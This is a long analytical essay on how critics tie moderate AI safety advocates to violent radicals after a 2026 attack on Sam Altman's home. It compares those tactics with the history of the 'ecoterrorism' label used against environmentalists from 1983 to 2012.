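# How opponents use radical fringes to discredit moderate AI safety advocates

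## The people involved and the four ways of linking them

In April 2026, after a firebomb attack on the home of Sam Altman, who heads the AI company OpenAI, the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan posted a comment addressed to "the doomers", a usually hostile name for people who think AI may well destroy humanity. "This is the logical outcome of 'If we build it everyone dies'," he wrote. Lauren Feiner quotes the post in The Verge article *The attacks on Sam Altman are a warning for the AI world* and explains that Krishnan was misremembering the title of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by the AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Krishnan was claiming that the book's forecast leads by its own logic to violence, so people who spread the forecast share the blame when violence comes. He did not accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of knowing the attacker or of asking anyone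 to attack.

Most of the people this charge reaches don't want violence. They want AI to be tested, regulated or slowed, and they pursue this through ordinary means such as research, lobbying and marches. Their opponents often respond by linking them to someone more extreme. Critics of American environmentalists have done the same since the 1980s, when they brought the word "ecoterrorism" into use. After the attack on Altman's home, the protest group PauseAI complained, in a statement that Feiner also quotes, that "a handful of commentators have seized on this incident" to make the whole movement look dangerous. Such complaints are sometimes right, but sometimes the connection is real and the worry is reasonable. Judging each case requires knowing who the people are and exactly how they are connected.

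### The camps

AI safety researchers try to keep AI systems under human control and measure how dangerous those systems are. Policy groups take the results to governments and press for rules. Their worry is common among AI researchers. Scott Alexander's *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences, most of them academics without a company job. Over half saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power.

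Much of the money and many of the staff for this work came from effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses reasoning and evidence to try to do the most good. According to *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026), EA took off in the 2010s with causes such as malaria prevention and farm animal welfare. AI became a major cause later, especially among "longtermists", who give high priority to protecting future generations. EA also has ties to AI companies. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), an EA-linked funder, reportedly gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Many of the early staff and funders of OpenAI's rival Anthropic had EA connections, although neither of the siblings who run Anthropic, Dario and Daniela Amodei, has identified as an effective altruist.

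The rationalist community is centered on the website LessWrong, where Yudkowsky and others developed many of the arguments about AI risk. It overlaps with EA but is distinct from it. Neither movement keeps a membership list, so calling someone a "member" of either is imprecise.

PauseAI and Stop AI are separate protest groups whose names are easily confused. Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023, according to Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*. PauseAI keeps to lawful protest, and Holly Elmore leads a separate American organisation, PauseAI US. Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter had both been involved in PauseAI but wanted civil disobedience, meaning openly and nonviolently breaking laws. "I kicked them out," Elmore told Goldman. They started Stop AI in 2024, and the group removed them in 2025 after what it calls "provocative statements regarding violence", according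 to Clare Duffy's CNN article *The attack on Sam Altman exposed a dark underbelly*.

Accelerationists, on the other side, hold that people should develop AI as fast as possible with little restraint. The investor Marc Andreessen is the best known. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2024) attributes to him the creed of "effective accelerationism", or e/acc, a name that plays on effective altruism. His firm, Andreessen Horowitz, pays for political advocacy against AI regulation, and Krishnan was a general partner there before joining the White House, as TechCrunch's *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* notes. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, has given $50 million to Leading the Future, a political committee that opposes regulation and congressional candidates who favour it, according to Robert Wright's *Why Altman (and AI) is under attack* (2026).

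Sociologists call organised opposition to a movement a counter-movement. The term covers companies, donors, officials and commentators, and does not imply that anyone gives them orders. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (2026), Tyler Johnston, a hostile observer of the industry's political groups, found that some of the busiest critics of AI safety had no known industry ties. A few were on the left and thought the talk of danger was industry hype.

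### Moderates and their radical flank

Moderates seek change by lawful and conventional means. A movement's radical flank is the part whose goals or tactics go well beyond theirs. Both terms are relative. In *Radical Flank Effects*, the sociologist Herbert Haines classifies an actor as radical or moderate by how far outside audiences accept its aims, rhetoric and tactics as legitimate. By this definition, a moderate who asks for safety tests becomes a radical if opponents persuade those audiences that the demand is extreme, even though the demand hasn't changed.

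Chenoweth and Schock (2015), in *Do Contemporaneous Armed Challenges Affect the Outcomes of Mass Nonviolent Campaigns?*, distinguish three scales on which scholars place radicals: their methods, the amount of change they seek, and their rhetoric, ideology and willingness to compromise. In the AI dispute, the same person or group can rank very differently on different scales. PauseAI is moderate in method but fairly radical in its demand. Yudkowsky's forecast is extremely stark, but writing a book is a conventional method.

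The heads of the AI companies are even harder to place. Casey Newton, in Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts*, recalls that Altman in 2015 called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", and that in 2023 Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all signed a statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Their beliefs alone would group them with many of the people their allies call doomers, yet OpenAI lobbied against a California bill that would have set safety standards for the largest developers. Much of the tarring in this dispute relies on listeners hearing someone's extreme forecast and inferring that the person's methods must be extreme too, or soon will be.

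Haines began the systematic study of how radicals affect moderates in the 1980s, with the American civil rights movement. To test the popular view that militants harmed the cause, Haines tracked the money that moderate organisations received from outsiders such as churches, unions, foundations, corporations and government. *An Imperfect Assessment of Movement Flank Actions*, Mary Nell Morgan's 1990 review of Haines's book, describes this method. Support for the moderates rose as Black Power and the urban riots alarmed the country. In this positive radical flank effect, the militants made the moderates look like people one could deal with. Chenoweth and Schock object that funding is a short-term gain and may hide a long-term loss.

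A negative radical flank effect is a loss of support or influence that moderates suffer because of the radicals on their side. Chenoweth and Schock list the ways this can happen. Radicals may bring repression on everyone, scare off participants, discredit all challengers, or alienate third parties who might have helped. Discredit and alienation threaten AI safety advocates most, because they depend on lawmakers and on a public that knows little about them. For either to happen, an audience has to hear about the radicals and connect them with the moderates, and opponents can draw that connection for the audience. But this could backfire on opponents, because radical outbursts can also give a movement's moderates more credibility, according to Doug McAdam, a Stanford sociologist whom Duffy interviewed about the attack on Altman's home. Researchers have not settled which effect usually prevails.

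### When an association is fair evidence

Guilt by association means judging a person or claim by the conduct of others connected with them, regardless of their own merits. According to Excelsior OWL's *Guilt by Association Fallacy*, a guide for student writers, the connection can be factually accurate, but it is a mistake to conclude from it that the person's arguments can be disregarded. The philosopher Douglas Walton, whose view Scientific American summarises, accepts attacks on a person when their character bears on the point at issue.

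For an association to be fair, the tie must be real and must bear on the particular thing the accuser wants to prove. Suppose a violent man had organised events for a protest group and its leaders knew of his threats. A donor deciding whether to trust those leaders should weigh that heavily, but it has no bearing on whether a bill on AI testing is well drafted or whether advanced AI is dangerous. Shared membership, funding, endorsement and the foreseeable effects of speech can all be good evidence about trustworthiness and responsibility. Funding can also be a reason to discount someone's unsupported word, but none of the four can refute an argument that anyone can check.

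American law has a stricter version of the test, which the U.S. Supreme Court set out in *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware Co.* (1982). In 1966 black residents of Claiborne County, Mississippi, began a boycott of white merchants. Most of it was peaceful, but some people committed or threatened violence. A state court held 130 defendants, including the NAACP, the country's leading civil rights organisation, jointly liable for about $1.25 million. The Supreme Court reversed the judgment. It held that a person is not liable for belonging to a group in which some members commit violence unless the group itself has unlawful goals and the person specifically intends to further them. Charles Evers, a local leader, was not liable for his speeches because they neither incited violence nor specifically authorised it. The organisation is liable only for acts that it authorised or later ratified.

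Those rules determine who pays damages, and critics can reasonably apply a looser standard in public debate. Wright proposes one in which speakers are not morally responsible for violence that they neither espoused nor meant to encourage, but it is legitimate to argue that some kinds of speech make violence more likely. The first half is a little too generous, because people do blame a speaker who could see the harm coming and carried on regardless. Foreseeability therefore belongs among the fair grounds for criticism. Moderates who call such criticism a smear also have to justify that charge. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies*, the burden of proof lies on whoever alleges a fallacy, and naming one does not replace examining the case.

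### The four links

Accusers tie moderates to extremists in four main ways: by membership, money, causation and implication. An invented case shows how they differ. A town plans to build a waste incinerator. A residents' group, the Valley League, says the fumes will kill children and asks the council to refuse the permit. One night a man named Harris burns down the site office.

"Harris was one of theirs," the contractor tells the newspaper. The strength of this membership link depends on what Harris did in the League. If he sat on its committee, or if its officers knew what he was planning, records and witnesses will confirm it. If he had only signed up for a newsletter open to anyone, the link is true in a sense but means almost nothing. The startup investor Garry Tan, in *From AI Doomerism to Molotov Cocktail*, calls the man charged with the attack on Altman's home "a 20-year-old PauseAI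 member" who held six "community roles" there. PauseAI says that he joined its open server on Discord, a chat platform, and had no role in the organisation. Both may be describing the same facts, since a "role" on Discord is a label on an account and may carry no duties.

The money link is the claim that "they paid for it." A charity gave the League a grant, and the contractor discovers that the charity also paid for a summer course that Harris once attended. The relevant evidence is who paid whom, when, for what purpose and with what knowledge, and the size of the charity's budget is irrelevant. A payment to Harris for petrol would prove the link, while a grant for air-quality tests would count against it.

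In the AI dispute, opponents usually use the money link to make a different accusation, that donors have bought the alarm itself. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Eva Roytburg, 2025) reports that David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, spoke of a $1 billion "Doomer Industrial Complex". The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, is indeed PauseAI's largest single funder, according to Goldman. But a grant to a protest group shows that someone wanted the protest to happen, not that the protesters would think differently without the money. Showing that would require evidence such as people changing their views when the grants arrived. The same applies to Brockman's $50 million on the other side.

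The causation link is the hardest to settle. The contractor makes it by saying "Their words drove him to it" because Harris had a League leaflet in his coat. The claim is stronger if Harris read the leaflet before he made his plan, gave its claims as his reason and had no history of setting fires. It is weaker if he looked for leaflets after buying the petrol. Even strong evidence in one case would not show whether such leaflets make arson more common. That would require comparing people who read them with similar people who did not. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes a newsletter against AI alarm, told Goldman that apocalyptic rhetoric can radicalise young and anxious followers "even without explicit calls for violence". That is plausible, and an article in Tech Policy Press makes a similar case for toning down the rhetoric. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University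 of Bath, accepts that there is extremism at the margins but thinks it wrong to blame violence on the mere existence of protest groups. Wright suggests a different cause, the impression that rich men have closed off the political route to regulation, and the suspect's lawyer suggests a mental health crisis. If forecasts of extinction do contribute to violence, Altman's own sentence of 2015 is one of those forecasts.

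The implication link does not depend on any facts about Harris. The contractor says, "If they truly believed it would kill children, they would have burned it down themselves," which implies that the League is either dangerous or lying. This is a claim about what a belief commits people to, so the way to test it is to write out the argument and look for missing premises. Getting from "the incinerator will kill children" to "burn it" requires at least the further claims that burning it would stop the project, that no lawful course would work better and that no moral rule forbids it. Showing that the League accepts all of these claims would confirm the link, but the link fails if a League member sincerely rejects any of them. The League's peaceful conduct should count as evidence too, but the accuser treats each quiet year as further proof of insincerity.

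In practice, opponents combine the links. Krishnan's post moved from causation ("what they have helped incite") to implication ("the logical outcome") in two sentences. Tan uses all four in a single essay and ends by charging that Yudkowsky's restraint is "strategic, not moral". Replying to one link doesn't answer the others, which is part of why PauseAI's statement about its Discord server did so little to settle the argument.

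### Strategy and sincere alarm

People who make these links may be trying to defeat a bill, or they may be frightened, as they have had reason to be. *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* (Ellis, Elinson and Li, 2026) describes a man who slipped into Anthropic's lobby five days after the attack on Altman's home and told a guard that someone was going to kill a top executive. People outside the industry were alarmed too. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that San Francisco's district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, asked the country to reflect on "often incendiary rhetoric" about AI.

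A plan, payment or script that several accusers shared before they spoke would prove a deliberate strategy. Outsiders rarely see such evidence, so they have to judge by conduct. A frightened person would be expected to apply the same standard to everyone who has forecast catastrophe, including company heads, to correct a false claim of membership once someone points it out, and to ask for guards and calmer language. A strategist benefits more from an accusation that spares allies, is repeated after being corrected and comes when a vote is near. Judging quickly is still risky. When OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said after the attack that some ideas about AI "do have consequences", a colleague, Jason Wolfe, publicly objected to lumping all critics together as doomers. Duffy records that Wolfe softened his objection after reading Lehane's full remarks.

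A person or company can also have more than one motive. In 2025, when OpenAI was sending subpoenas to nonprofits that had criticised it, Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI told TechCrunch that the company seemed convinced its critics were part of a conspiracy led by Elon Musk, and that it also wanted to silence them.

Johnston made the most systematic attempt to tell deliberate strategy from real alarm. Johnston used AI tools to collect more than 10,000 posts from September 2026 and earlier, and sorted them into nine lines of attack, including the claim that EA is a "doomer cult". All nine rose sharply after an Anthropic employee, Jacob Coxon, resigned with a public warning, and many of the busiest accounts had ties to the industry, its political groups or the White House. Because Johnston searched for accounts that were already pushing these lines, the sample cannot show how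 much of the hostility the industry produced. The sudden rise could also have come from many people separately reading the same viral post and disliking it. The trigger is better evidence, because it was a resignation rather than a firebombing, so fear of violence can hardly have been what mainly set these accounts off.

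## "Ecoterrorism" and the Unabomber as weapons against environmentalists, 1983–2012

### Ron Arnold's article

The word "ecoterrorism" came into general use through a magazine article, Reason's *Eco-Terrorism* (1983). Ron Arnold, who wrote it, had spent years in the environmental movement before turning against it. He began with a bombing in May 1982, when four dynamite blasts did $6 million of damage to an electrical substation on Vancouver Island and a group calling itself Direct Action claimed responsibility by letter. He grouped it with three smaller cases from the western United States. Arsonists had destroyed a $180,000 helicopter that a timber company leased for spraying herbicide, someone had burned a bridge in Montana, and someone had pulled up survey stakes along 2.5 miles of a planned oil road in Wyoming, at a cost of about $5,000. Arnold called all of this "ecotage" or "eco-terrorism",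 which he defined as "deliberate destruction of the artifacts of industrial civilization in the name of environmental protection".

The scholarly reference entry *Ecoterrorism* tentatively credits Arnold with coining the term and says that conservative media and politicians picked it up from his writings. The tactic is somewhat older than the term. SourceWatch's *Eco terrorism*, a page on a wiki critical of corporate public relations, dates the first efforts to link environmental protest with violence to 1977.

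Arnold concluded that protecting nature was only part of what environmentalists wanted and that their other goals looked "inimical to free minds and free markets". He later became a leader of Wise Use, a coalition of western loggers, miners, ranchers and property-rights campaigners who wanted more federal land open to industry and fewer environmental rules on private land. He worked from the Center for the Defense of Free Enterprise, a small advocacy group with similar aims in Bellevue, Washington.

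Some of the violence described in the article was against people. In 1980, in Oregon's Siskiyou National Forest, about 80 protesters, many carrying knives or clubs, confronted a crew spraying herbicide by hand. The ranger in charge said that protesters tore the spray rigs off the workers' backs and that a deputy stopped a man who came at him with a tree limb. Two years later, at a public meeting in California, a protester squirted an unidentified liquid into another ranger's face and was convicted of assault. Arnold was right that such things happened and that mainstream environmentalists seldom talked about them.

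The subtitle included the complaint that "the environmental mainstream stands by silently", and the mainstream was Arnold's larger target. His argument didn't require the Sierra Club to have committed any violence. He relied on the work of the social movement scholars Luther Gerlach and Virginia Hine, who described movements as loose networks with many leaders and no central command. Gerlach had found that a movement's moderate groups, "either purposely or inadvertently", use radical action to make their own demands look reasonable. This is the positive radical flank effect, which Haines went on to measure in the civil rights movement. Arnold summarized this as a claim that moderate groups "need ecoterrorists and other radicals". He left out "inadvertently", and so ignored the possibility that the Sierra Club benefited from crimes it neither wanted nor could have prevented, which would not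 make it responsible for them.

Arnold also alleged a link through membership, in a form that no evidence could rebut. He wrote that the movement's diffuse structure "can easily hide dozens of such people" among its members and staff, but he did not name one at the Sierra Club. His evidence was much better against Environmental Action, the group that had coordinated the first Earth Day in 1970 and had 25,000 members. It ran a contest for sabotage ideas and published the results in 1971 as a paperback, *Ecotage!*, which included advice on pulling up survey stakes and on wearing slick-soled boots to avoid leaving identifiable footprints. Critics could fairly hold it against an established group that it had published instructions for a crime under its own name. But the book does not show that the people who pulled up the stakes in Wyoming eleven years later had ever seen it, and Arnold allowed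 that the match might be a coincidence.

Arnold ended his case with a private quarrel. In 1980 Michael McCloskey, the Sierra Club's executive director, wrote to complain that Arnold's speeches made the club sound committed to destroying industrial civilization. Arnold replied that the club should publicly disavow people who did have that goal, and pointed out that its publications carried articles and advertisements from advocates of sabotage. McCloskey answered that the club had no more duty to "run around denouncing extremists" than the Republicans and Democrats had to keep condemning theirs. Arnold took this refusal to show that moderate groups indirectly promote eco-terrorism.

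Arnold's point about the publications was fair, since the club chose what it printed. The general demand for disavowal was unfair because it could be repeated after any stranger's crime, and a moderate who keeps denouncing strangers keeps reminding the public of a connection that may not exist. McCloskey's answer avoided that problem but gave Arnold a statement he could quote.

### Sabotage or terrorism

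The first objection to the word "ecoterrorism" came from Edward Abbey, whom Arnold had accused of glamorising the practice. Abbey's 1975 novel *The Monkey Wrench Gang* made heroes of a band of saboteurs. In Reason's *Letters* (1983), he wrote that terrorism means violence against people for intimidation and control, while sabotage means violence against machinery, and that it was unfair to confuse the two deliberately.

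Arnold opened his reply by remarking that "whoever defines the terms rules the resulting universe of discourse." He then cited the dictionary to argue that terrorism is the systematic use of terror as a means of coercion, which need not involve wounding anyone. He also argued that property rights are civil rights under American law, so force against a person's property is force against the person. He reported that police had captured the group charged with bombing the substation, and that its members also faced charges over explosions in Toronto that had seriously injured seven people. He wrote that Abbey's sabotage had "quickly slipped into people-terrorism".

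The Toronto injuries are Arnold's strongest evidence, because they suggest that people who start by attacking transformers may go on to injure people. But Direct Action is a doubtful example of an environmental group, since in its letter about the substation it also denounced patriarchy, imperialism and the industrial systems of both West and East. The dictionary argument fits only some of Arnold's incidents. A logger who finds a threatening note on a dynamited machine may well be terrified, but missing survey stakes probably didn't put anyone in stark fear.

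Police definitions favour Arnold, because many law enforcement agencies count any unlawful force "against persons or property" for political ends as terrorism, as *Searching for Ecoterrorism* (Fleming, 2024) explains. Critics reply that destroying cars is no more terrorism than stealing them is kidnapping. Vanderheiden's *Eco-terrorism or Justified Resistance?* also rejects the label for attacks on objects, but still asks what moral limits should bind the attackers.

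The word "terrorism" makes people picture deaths, while "sabotage" suggests broken machines. For environmentalists, the picture of deaths is nearly always wrong. Fleming cites a count by the researcher Michael Loadenthal of 11,562 illegal incidents associated with the environmental and animal rights movements between 1973 and 2010, of which only four were fatal attacks. The Unabomber committed three of them. An animal rights activist committed the fourth, the murder of the Dutch politician Pim Fortuyn, and said that he had done it to protect Muslims. Even so, Smith (2008), in *"Ecoterrorism"?*, a law review article hostile to the label, acknowledges that radical activists' often illegal tactics had cost industries millions of dollars.

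Arnold supplied the name "ecoterrorism" in 1983, but the national press took most of two decades to adopt the framing. A search on 20 common terms for environmental sabotage found 155 stories in six national American newspapers between 1984 and 2006. The marked shift towards framing such acts as terrorism began only in 2001, though before the attacks of September 11, and the language of fear also became more common. A count of stories can't show whether campaigners had finally persuaded editors or whether the crimes and the way officials described them had changed.

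Since then, people have also extended the term "eco-terrorism" to milder acts. In *Between Scare Quotes and Criminalization*, Wuebben, Nasrawin and Meinhold (2026) examined 204 news articles from 2020 to 2024 and found that officials, editorialists and private citizens often made the accusation, and that people have used it to discredit nonviolent civil disobedience, obstruction and symbolic sabotage.

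### Northern California, 1990

By the late 1980s the usual target was Earth First!, a radical group founded in 1980 and led by Dave Foreman, a former lobbyist for the Wilderness Society. It openly favoured "monkeywrenching", or small-scale sabotage, which Foreman said must never be aimed at living things. In 1988 a witness before Congress called its activists "ecoterrorists".

One of the group's tactics, tree spiking, frightened timber workers with good reason. It involves hammering spikes into trees to make sawing them dangerous or costly. In 1987 a saw blade at a mill in Cloverdale, California, hit a spike and shattered, breaking a young worker's jaw. Nobody ever established who drove the spike in.

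After the financier Charles Hurwitz took over the Pacific Lumber Company, Earth First! also fought its logging of ancient redwoods. The company's public statement, *The Truth Vs. Preservationists*, shows how useful the ecoterrorism label was. It responded to a run of hostile articles in the national press by tracing them to a lawyer who was contesting the takeover, a member of a family that had held stock, several disgruntled former employees, and Earth First!, the group "that advocates eco-terrorism such as tree spiking". This description of Earth First!'s views on spiking was fairly accurate, but it had no bearing on whether the lawyer and the former employees were right about the takeover.

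In the spring of 1990, Earth First! organisers planned a season of mass nonviolent protest called Redwood Summer, originally named Mississippi Summer after the 1964 civil rights campaign. On April 10 one of the organisers, Judi Bari, wrote in a local newspaper that the timber company Louisiana-Pacific, a state senator and a union representative were all saying the plan would provoke violence (*Earth First! Replies to Critics*, Bari 1990). The next day Northern California Earth First! (1990) held a press conference at a Louisiana-Pacific mill and renounced tree spiking. Several other West Coast groups did the same. The movement's national journal printed the text of the renunciation without endorsing it, and reported that the decision had left some members "confused or dismayed".

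A radical group had done roughly what Arnold asked of the Sierra Club, though doing so somewhat weakened its unity. Around the same time, papers promising violence in the coming summer began to circulate under Earth First!'s name. According to SourceWatch's *Eco-terrorism hoaxes*, one of them called for attacks on "the mega-machine".

The main evidence about these papers surfaced by accident. Pacific Lumber had sued two activists, Darryl Cherney and George Shook, for $25,000 for sitting in a redwood, and the activists' lawyer used the suit to obtain internal company memos. *The PALCO Papers* (Bari, 1991) printed several. On April 18, 1990, the public relations manager, David Galitz, sent the company's president a flyer bearing the Earth First! logo. Because it misspelled Cherney's first name, Galitz wrote, "we are not sure who put it out". Bari says the company still went on distributing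 the flyer to city newspapers through its public relations firm, Hill & Knowlton, and that Jane Kay, a reporter at the San Francisco Examiner, criticised this in print on April 25.

Bari's account needs some care because she was a target of the papers and an opponent of the company. The papers were likely forged, given the misspelling and the renunciation a few days earlier. Hill & Knowlton probably sent them out, since Bari names a reporter and a date that anyone could check. But she goes too far in calling the memo an acknowledgement that the paper was fake, because Galitz only expressed doubt about who wrote it. She also refers to both a flyer and a press release, so it is slightly uncertain whether Galitz's doubts concerned the same sheet that reached the newspapers. The memos do not identify the forger.

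Even on the cautious reading, a company's agents gave the press a document that made its opponents look violent, though the company had reason to doubt it. Other memos make it hard to attribute this to fear. After a logger knocked down the organiser Greg King at a demonstration in 1989, Galitz wrote to senior management that the "fine fellow" who did it had a dinner invitation. The supposed link between the activists and violence was membership, which someone had invented. Forgers attributed violent statements to people who were publicly promising nonviolence.

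On May 24, 1990, a pipe bomb exploded under the driver's seat of Bari's car in Oakland while she and Cherney were on their way to organise for Redwood Summer. It fractured her pelvis and crushed her tailbone. The FBI and the Oakland police arrested both of them within hours. According to CBS News' *Activists Win Bomb Blast Court Battle*, investigators theorised that the pair were carrying the bomb to commit sabotage and that it went off by accident. By May 29, according to Bari, Galitz was circulating a note from a state senator, Jim Nielsen, who hoped that the explosion would persuade "'eco-terrorists' to cease their destructive, life-threatening behavior".

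The Los Angeles Times (1990) reported that someone signing as "the Lord's avenger" had written to a newspaper claiming to have planted the bomb to punish Bari. The letter included details of the device that the authorities had not released. About six weeks after the arrests, prosecutors dropped the charges for lack of evidence. When Grist reported on the case in 2002, the authorities had charged nobody else.

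Bari and Cherney sued. Bari died of cancer in 1997, and on June 11, 2002, after a six-week trial and 17 days of deliberation, a federal jury awarded $2.9 million to her estate and $1.5 million to Cherney. The jurors found six of the seven defendants (three FBI agents and three Oakland officers) liable for violating the activists' First Amendment right to free speech and Fourth Amendment protections against unlawful arrests and searches. According to Earth Island Journal's *Jury awards Bari, Cherney $4.4 million*, the violations included a press campaign that called Earth First! a terrorist organisation and the two activists bombers. The journal sympathised with the plaintiffs, but High Country News (2002) also reported a finding that officers had framed the pair to quash their political work. The FBI and the city settled the following year instead of appealing.

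The verdict established that officials had no right to make the most damaging link anyone had drawn between Earth First! and violence against people, though it did not identify the bomber. It came twelve years after the arrests, long after Redwood Summer had ended.

Two days before a close national election in Australia in 1993, someone left a fake bomb without detonators on a railway line in Tasmania, beside a banner reading "Save the Tarkine: Earth First" (the Tarkine is a large rainforest). According to SourceWatch, the timber industry and the state premier blamed environmentalists, and the Greens missed the last Senate seat by less than 1% of the vote. Six months later the police said they had no evidence that Earth First! was involved. An internal police memo called the device an elaborate hoax and did not rule out that loggers had planted it. Nobody can say who left it or whether the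 scare moved enough votes to matter, but an accusation like this can influence an election even if the police later find no evidence for it.

### Kaczynski and Gore

Between 1978 and 1995 Ted Kaczynski, a former mathematics professor whom the FBI called the Unabomber, killed three people and injured 23 with bombs. In September 1995 The Washington Post and The New York Times jointly published his 35,000-word manifesto, in which he condemned industrial society and praised "wild nature". For the first time, opponents of environmentalism could point to a murderer who used some of the movement's vocabulary.

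The right was also retaliating, Fleming writes. In April of that year, an anti-government extremist, Timothy McVeigh, had bombed a federal building in Oklahoma City, and people on the American left had blamed the Republican Party and the National Rifle Association. When the manifesto appeared five months later, the commentator Tony Snow, a former speechwriter for the first President Bush, said the most striking thing about it was how much it sounded like *Earth in the Balance*, a book by Al Gore, then vice president.

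Fleming tested the claim against Kaczynski's journals, drafts and letters, which earlier writers on his ideology had not used. Some of the connection is real. Kaczynski read the Earth First! Journal and another radical paper, *Live Wild or Die*, and apparently used the second to pick some of his targets. He took his concept of wildness from the environmental historian Roderick Nash and had held it since at least 1969, so he did not adopt it late as a disguise. But he did not hear of Earth First! until about 1987, nearly a decade after his first bomb. His central complaint was that technology thwarts human instincts, and he considered saving wilderness a side issue. He wrote an essay of advice to Earth First!, hoping to steer it away from ecology and towards attacking technology itself. He acknowledged in 1995 that the "overwhelming majority" of radical environmentalists opposed violence against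 human beings.

Scholars disagree about whether Kaczynski belongs among radical environmentalists. Barnett (2015), in *20 Years Later*, describes the manifesto as radical environmentalist rhetoric that could reach future extremists. Fleming has better evidence about Kaczynski's motives, but Barnett could still be right about the manifesto's effect on readers. If *Live Wild or Die*, an obscure radical paper, helped Kaczynski choose victims, its editors deserved hard questions, but that was no reason to direct the same questions at the vice president.

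Arnold's 1997 book linked the environmental movement to the Unabomber in its full title, *Eco Terror: The Violent Agenda to Save Nature – The World of the Unabomber* (reviewed in McTague, 1999). Arnold could cite scholars who had no stake in the timber industry. Taylor (1998), in *Religion violence and radical environmentalism*, points out that the terrorism charge predated the manifesto and did not come only from the movement's enemies. Brent Smith, who studied American terrorism, had warned that ecoterrorism would become "a major threat before the turn of the century". Martha Lee, who studied Earth First!, thought that groups expecting an apocalypse would be the most willing to use any tactic. Arnold used Lee's work to support his claim that ecoterror was already widespread, but Lee had made a much weaker claim, a forecast about certain factions.

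A simpler attack was a web quiz that asked readers to tell Gore's writing from the Unabomber's. Reason's *Sources* (1997) advertised it that June with two sample passages about modern life. According to one, technology does not bring "completely satisfactory fulfillment". According to the other, the exhilaration that industrial power brings "is not true fulfillment".

The quiz is funny, and its passages are hard to tell apart, but its author had to pick them for their similarity from Kaczynski's 35,000-word manifesto and Gore's book. Unease about whether machines make people happy is also much older than either man. Kaczynski borrowed heavily from Jacques Ellul, a French sociologist of technology, and someone could probably build a similar quiz by pairing Ellul with sermons. The passages include nothing about what made Kaczynski notorious or what Gore proposed to do about pollution.

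No one could refute the quiz, because it made no claim, such as that Gore had known, paid or inspired Kaczynski. At most, it implied that a man who wrote such sentences was partway to becoming a bomber, and it left readers to supply the argument. Gore could hardly reply without explaining in public how he differed from a serial murderer.

### The Heartland billboard

In May 2012 the Heartland Institute, a free-market think tank in Chicago that disputes the case for alarm about climate change, put Kaczynski's photograph on a digital billboard over the Eisenhower Expressway with the words "I still believe in global warming. Do you?" and its web address. According to *Advocacy: For Heartland Board, Failed Climate Attack Was a Surprise* (Lehmann, 2012), the sign went live on the afternoon of Thursday, May 3, and Heartland cancelled it before the Friday rush hour. Live Science's *New Billboards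 Compare Climate Scientists and Unabomber, Mass Murderers*, citing a Heartland spokesperson, gives the starting date as May 4. On either account, the sign was up for about a day at most.

Heartland had planned a series, with the murderer and cult leader Charles Manson and the Cuban ruler Fidel Castro to follow, and possibly Osama bin Laden later. Its press release said the best-known believers in global warming were not scientists but "murderers, tyrants and madmen", though it conceded, as HuffPost (2012) noted, that "not all global warming alarmists are murderers or tyrants". Legal Planet's *Murderers tyrants global warming and the Heartland Institute* (2012) reproduces a passage in which Heartland explained its message, that still believing in man-made warming was "more than a little nutty" and that "some really crazy people" used it to justify frightening behaviour.

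The sign's argument is little more than guilt by association, since a belief is not discredited because Kaczynski held it. Heartland's president, Joseph Bast, gave several defences of the sign that are hard to reconcile. He called it an experiment and a deliberate provocation that turned the alarmists' "own tactics" against them, and he refused to apologise. DeSmog's *Heartland's Joe Bast lashes out at Institute's own "friends"* (2012) pointed out that by the middle of the month he was saying Heartland had admitted the sign was "in poor taste and a mistake". *Heartland Facing Uncertain Future as Staff, Cash Dries Up* (Goldenberg 2012) quotes him insisting that it was also "factual", because concern over man-made global warming had motivated the Unabomber's crimes.

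That last defence turned an implication into a causal claim, and the evidence is against it. According to Fleming's reading of the private papers, Kaczynski acted from a hatred of technology that he had formed by the early 1970s, not from concern for ecology.

A group called Forecast the Facts urged Heartland's corporate donors to leave, and campaigners spent little time rebutting the comparison to murderers. The insurers State Farm and USAA left, as did the drinks company Diageo and the Association of Bermuda Insurers and Reinsurers, which had given $125,000 over two years. Los Angeles Times' *Unabomber billboard continues to hurt Heartland Institute* (2012) reports that two speakers also withdrew from Heartland's coming conference. One, the economist Ross McKitrick, wrote that Heartland could not claim to want a debate "while equating the other side to terrorists and mass murderers".

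The staff loss was worse. Eli Lehrer, who headed Heartland's Washington office, left with six colleagues, all but one of the team, and founded the R Street Institute. The office worked mainly on insurance, and insurers had supplied much of its money. Lehrer told Insurance Journal (2012) that a great many people see a significant risk in climate change, and that likening them to terrorists "withdraws you from rational debate". Insurers price such risks, so the billboard had in effect insulted Heartland's own funders.

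The sign's financial cost to Heartland is less certain. The usual estimate, at least $825,000 or more than 35% of the corporate donations Heartland expected that year, comes from Forecast the Facts, which was running the boycott. Heartland told Chicago magazine that individual giving had soared, and Bast wrote that new money more than covered the losses. But at the close of the conference, he told the audience that Heartland had to "scramble to make payroll", according to Mother Jones' *Heartland Institute in Financial Crisis After Billboard Controversy* (2012). Some of the trouble predated the sign. Heartland had already planned layoffs or pay cuts for nine employees, and in February the scientist Peter Gleick had obtained its donor list by deception, which made some companies nervous. The Illinois coal lobby and the conservative Heritage Foundation began sponsoring the conference after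 other sponsors left.

Earlier versions of the smear had done little harm to the people who made them. Arnold and the quiz's writer were mostly addressing people who already disliked environmentalists, and they attacked a movement or one politician. Heartland attacked anyone who accepted that the planet was warming, including many of its own funders, and put its name on the accusation. Bast had not consulted the board, and one of its 14 directors quit. Even Jim Sensenbrenner, the only member of Congress to attend the conference, used his speech to criticise "unsavory tactics".

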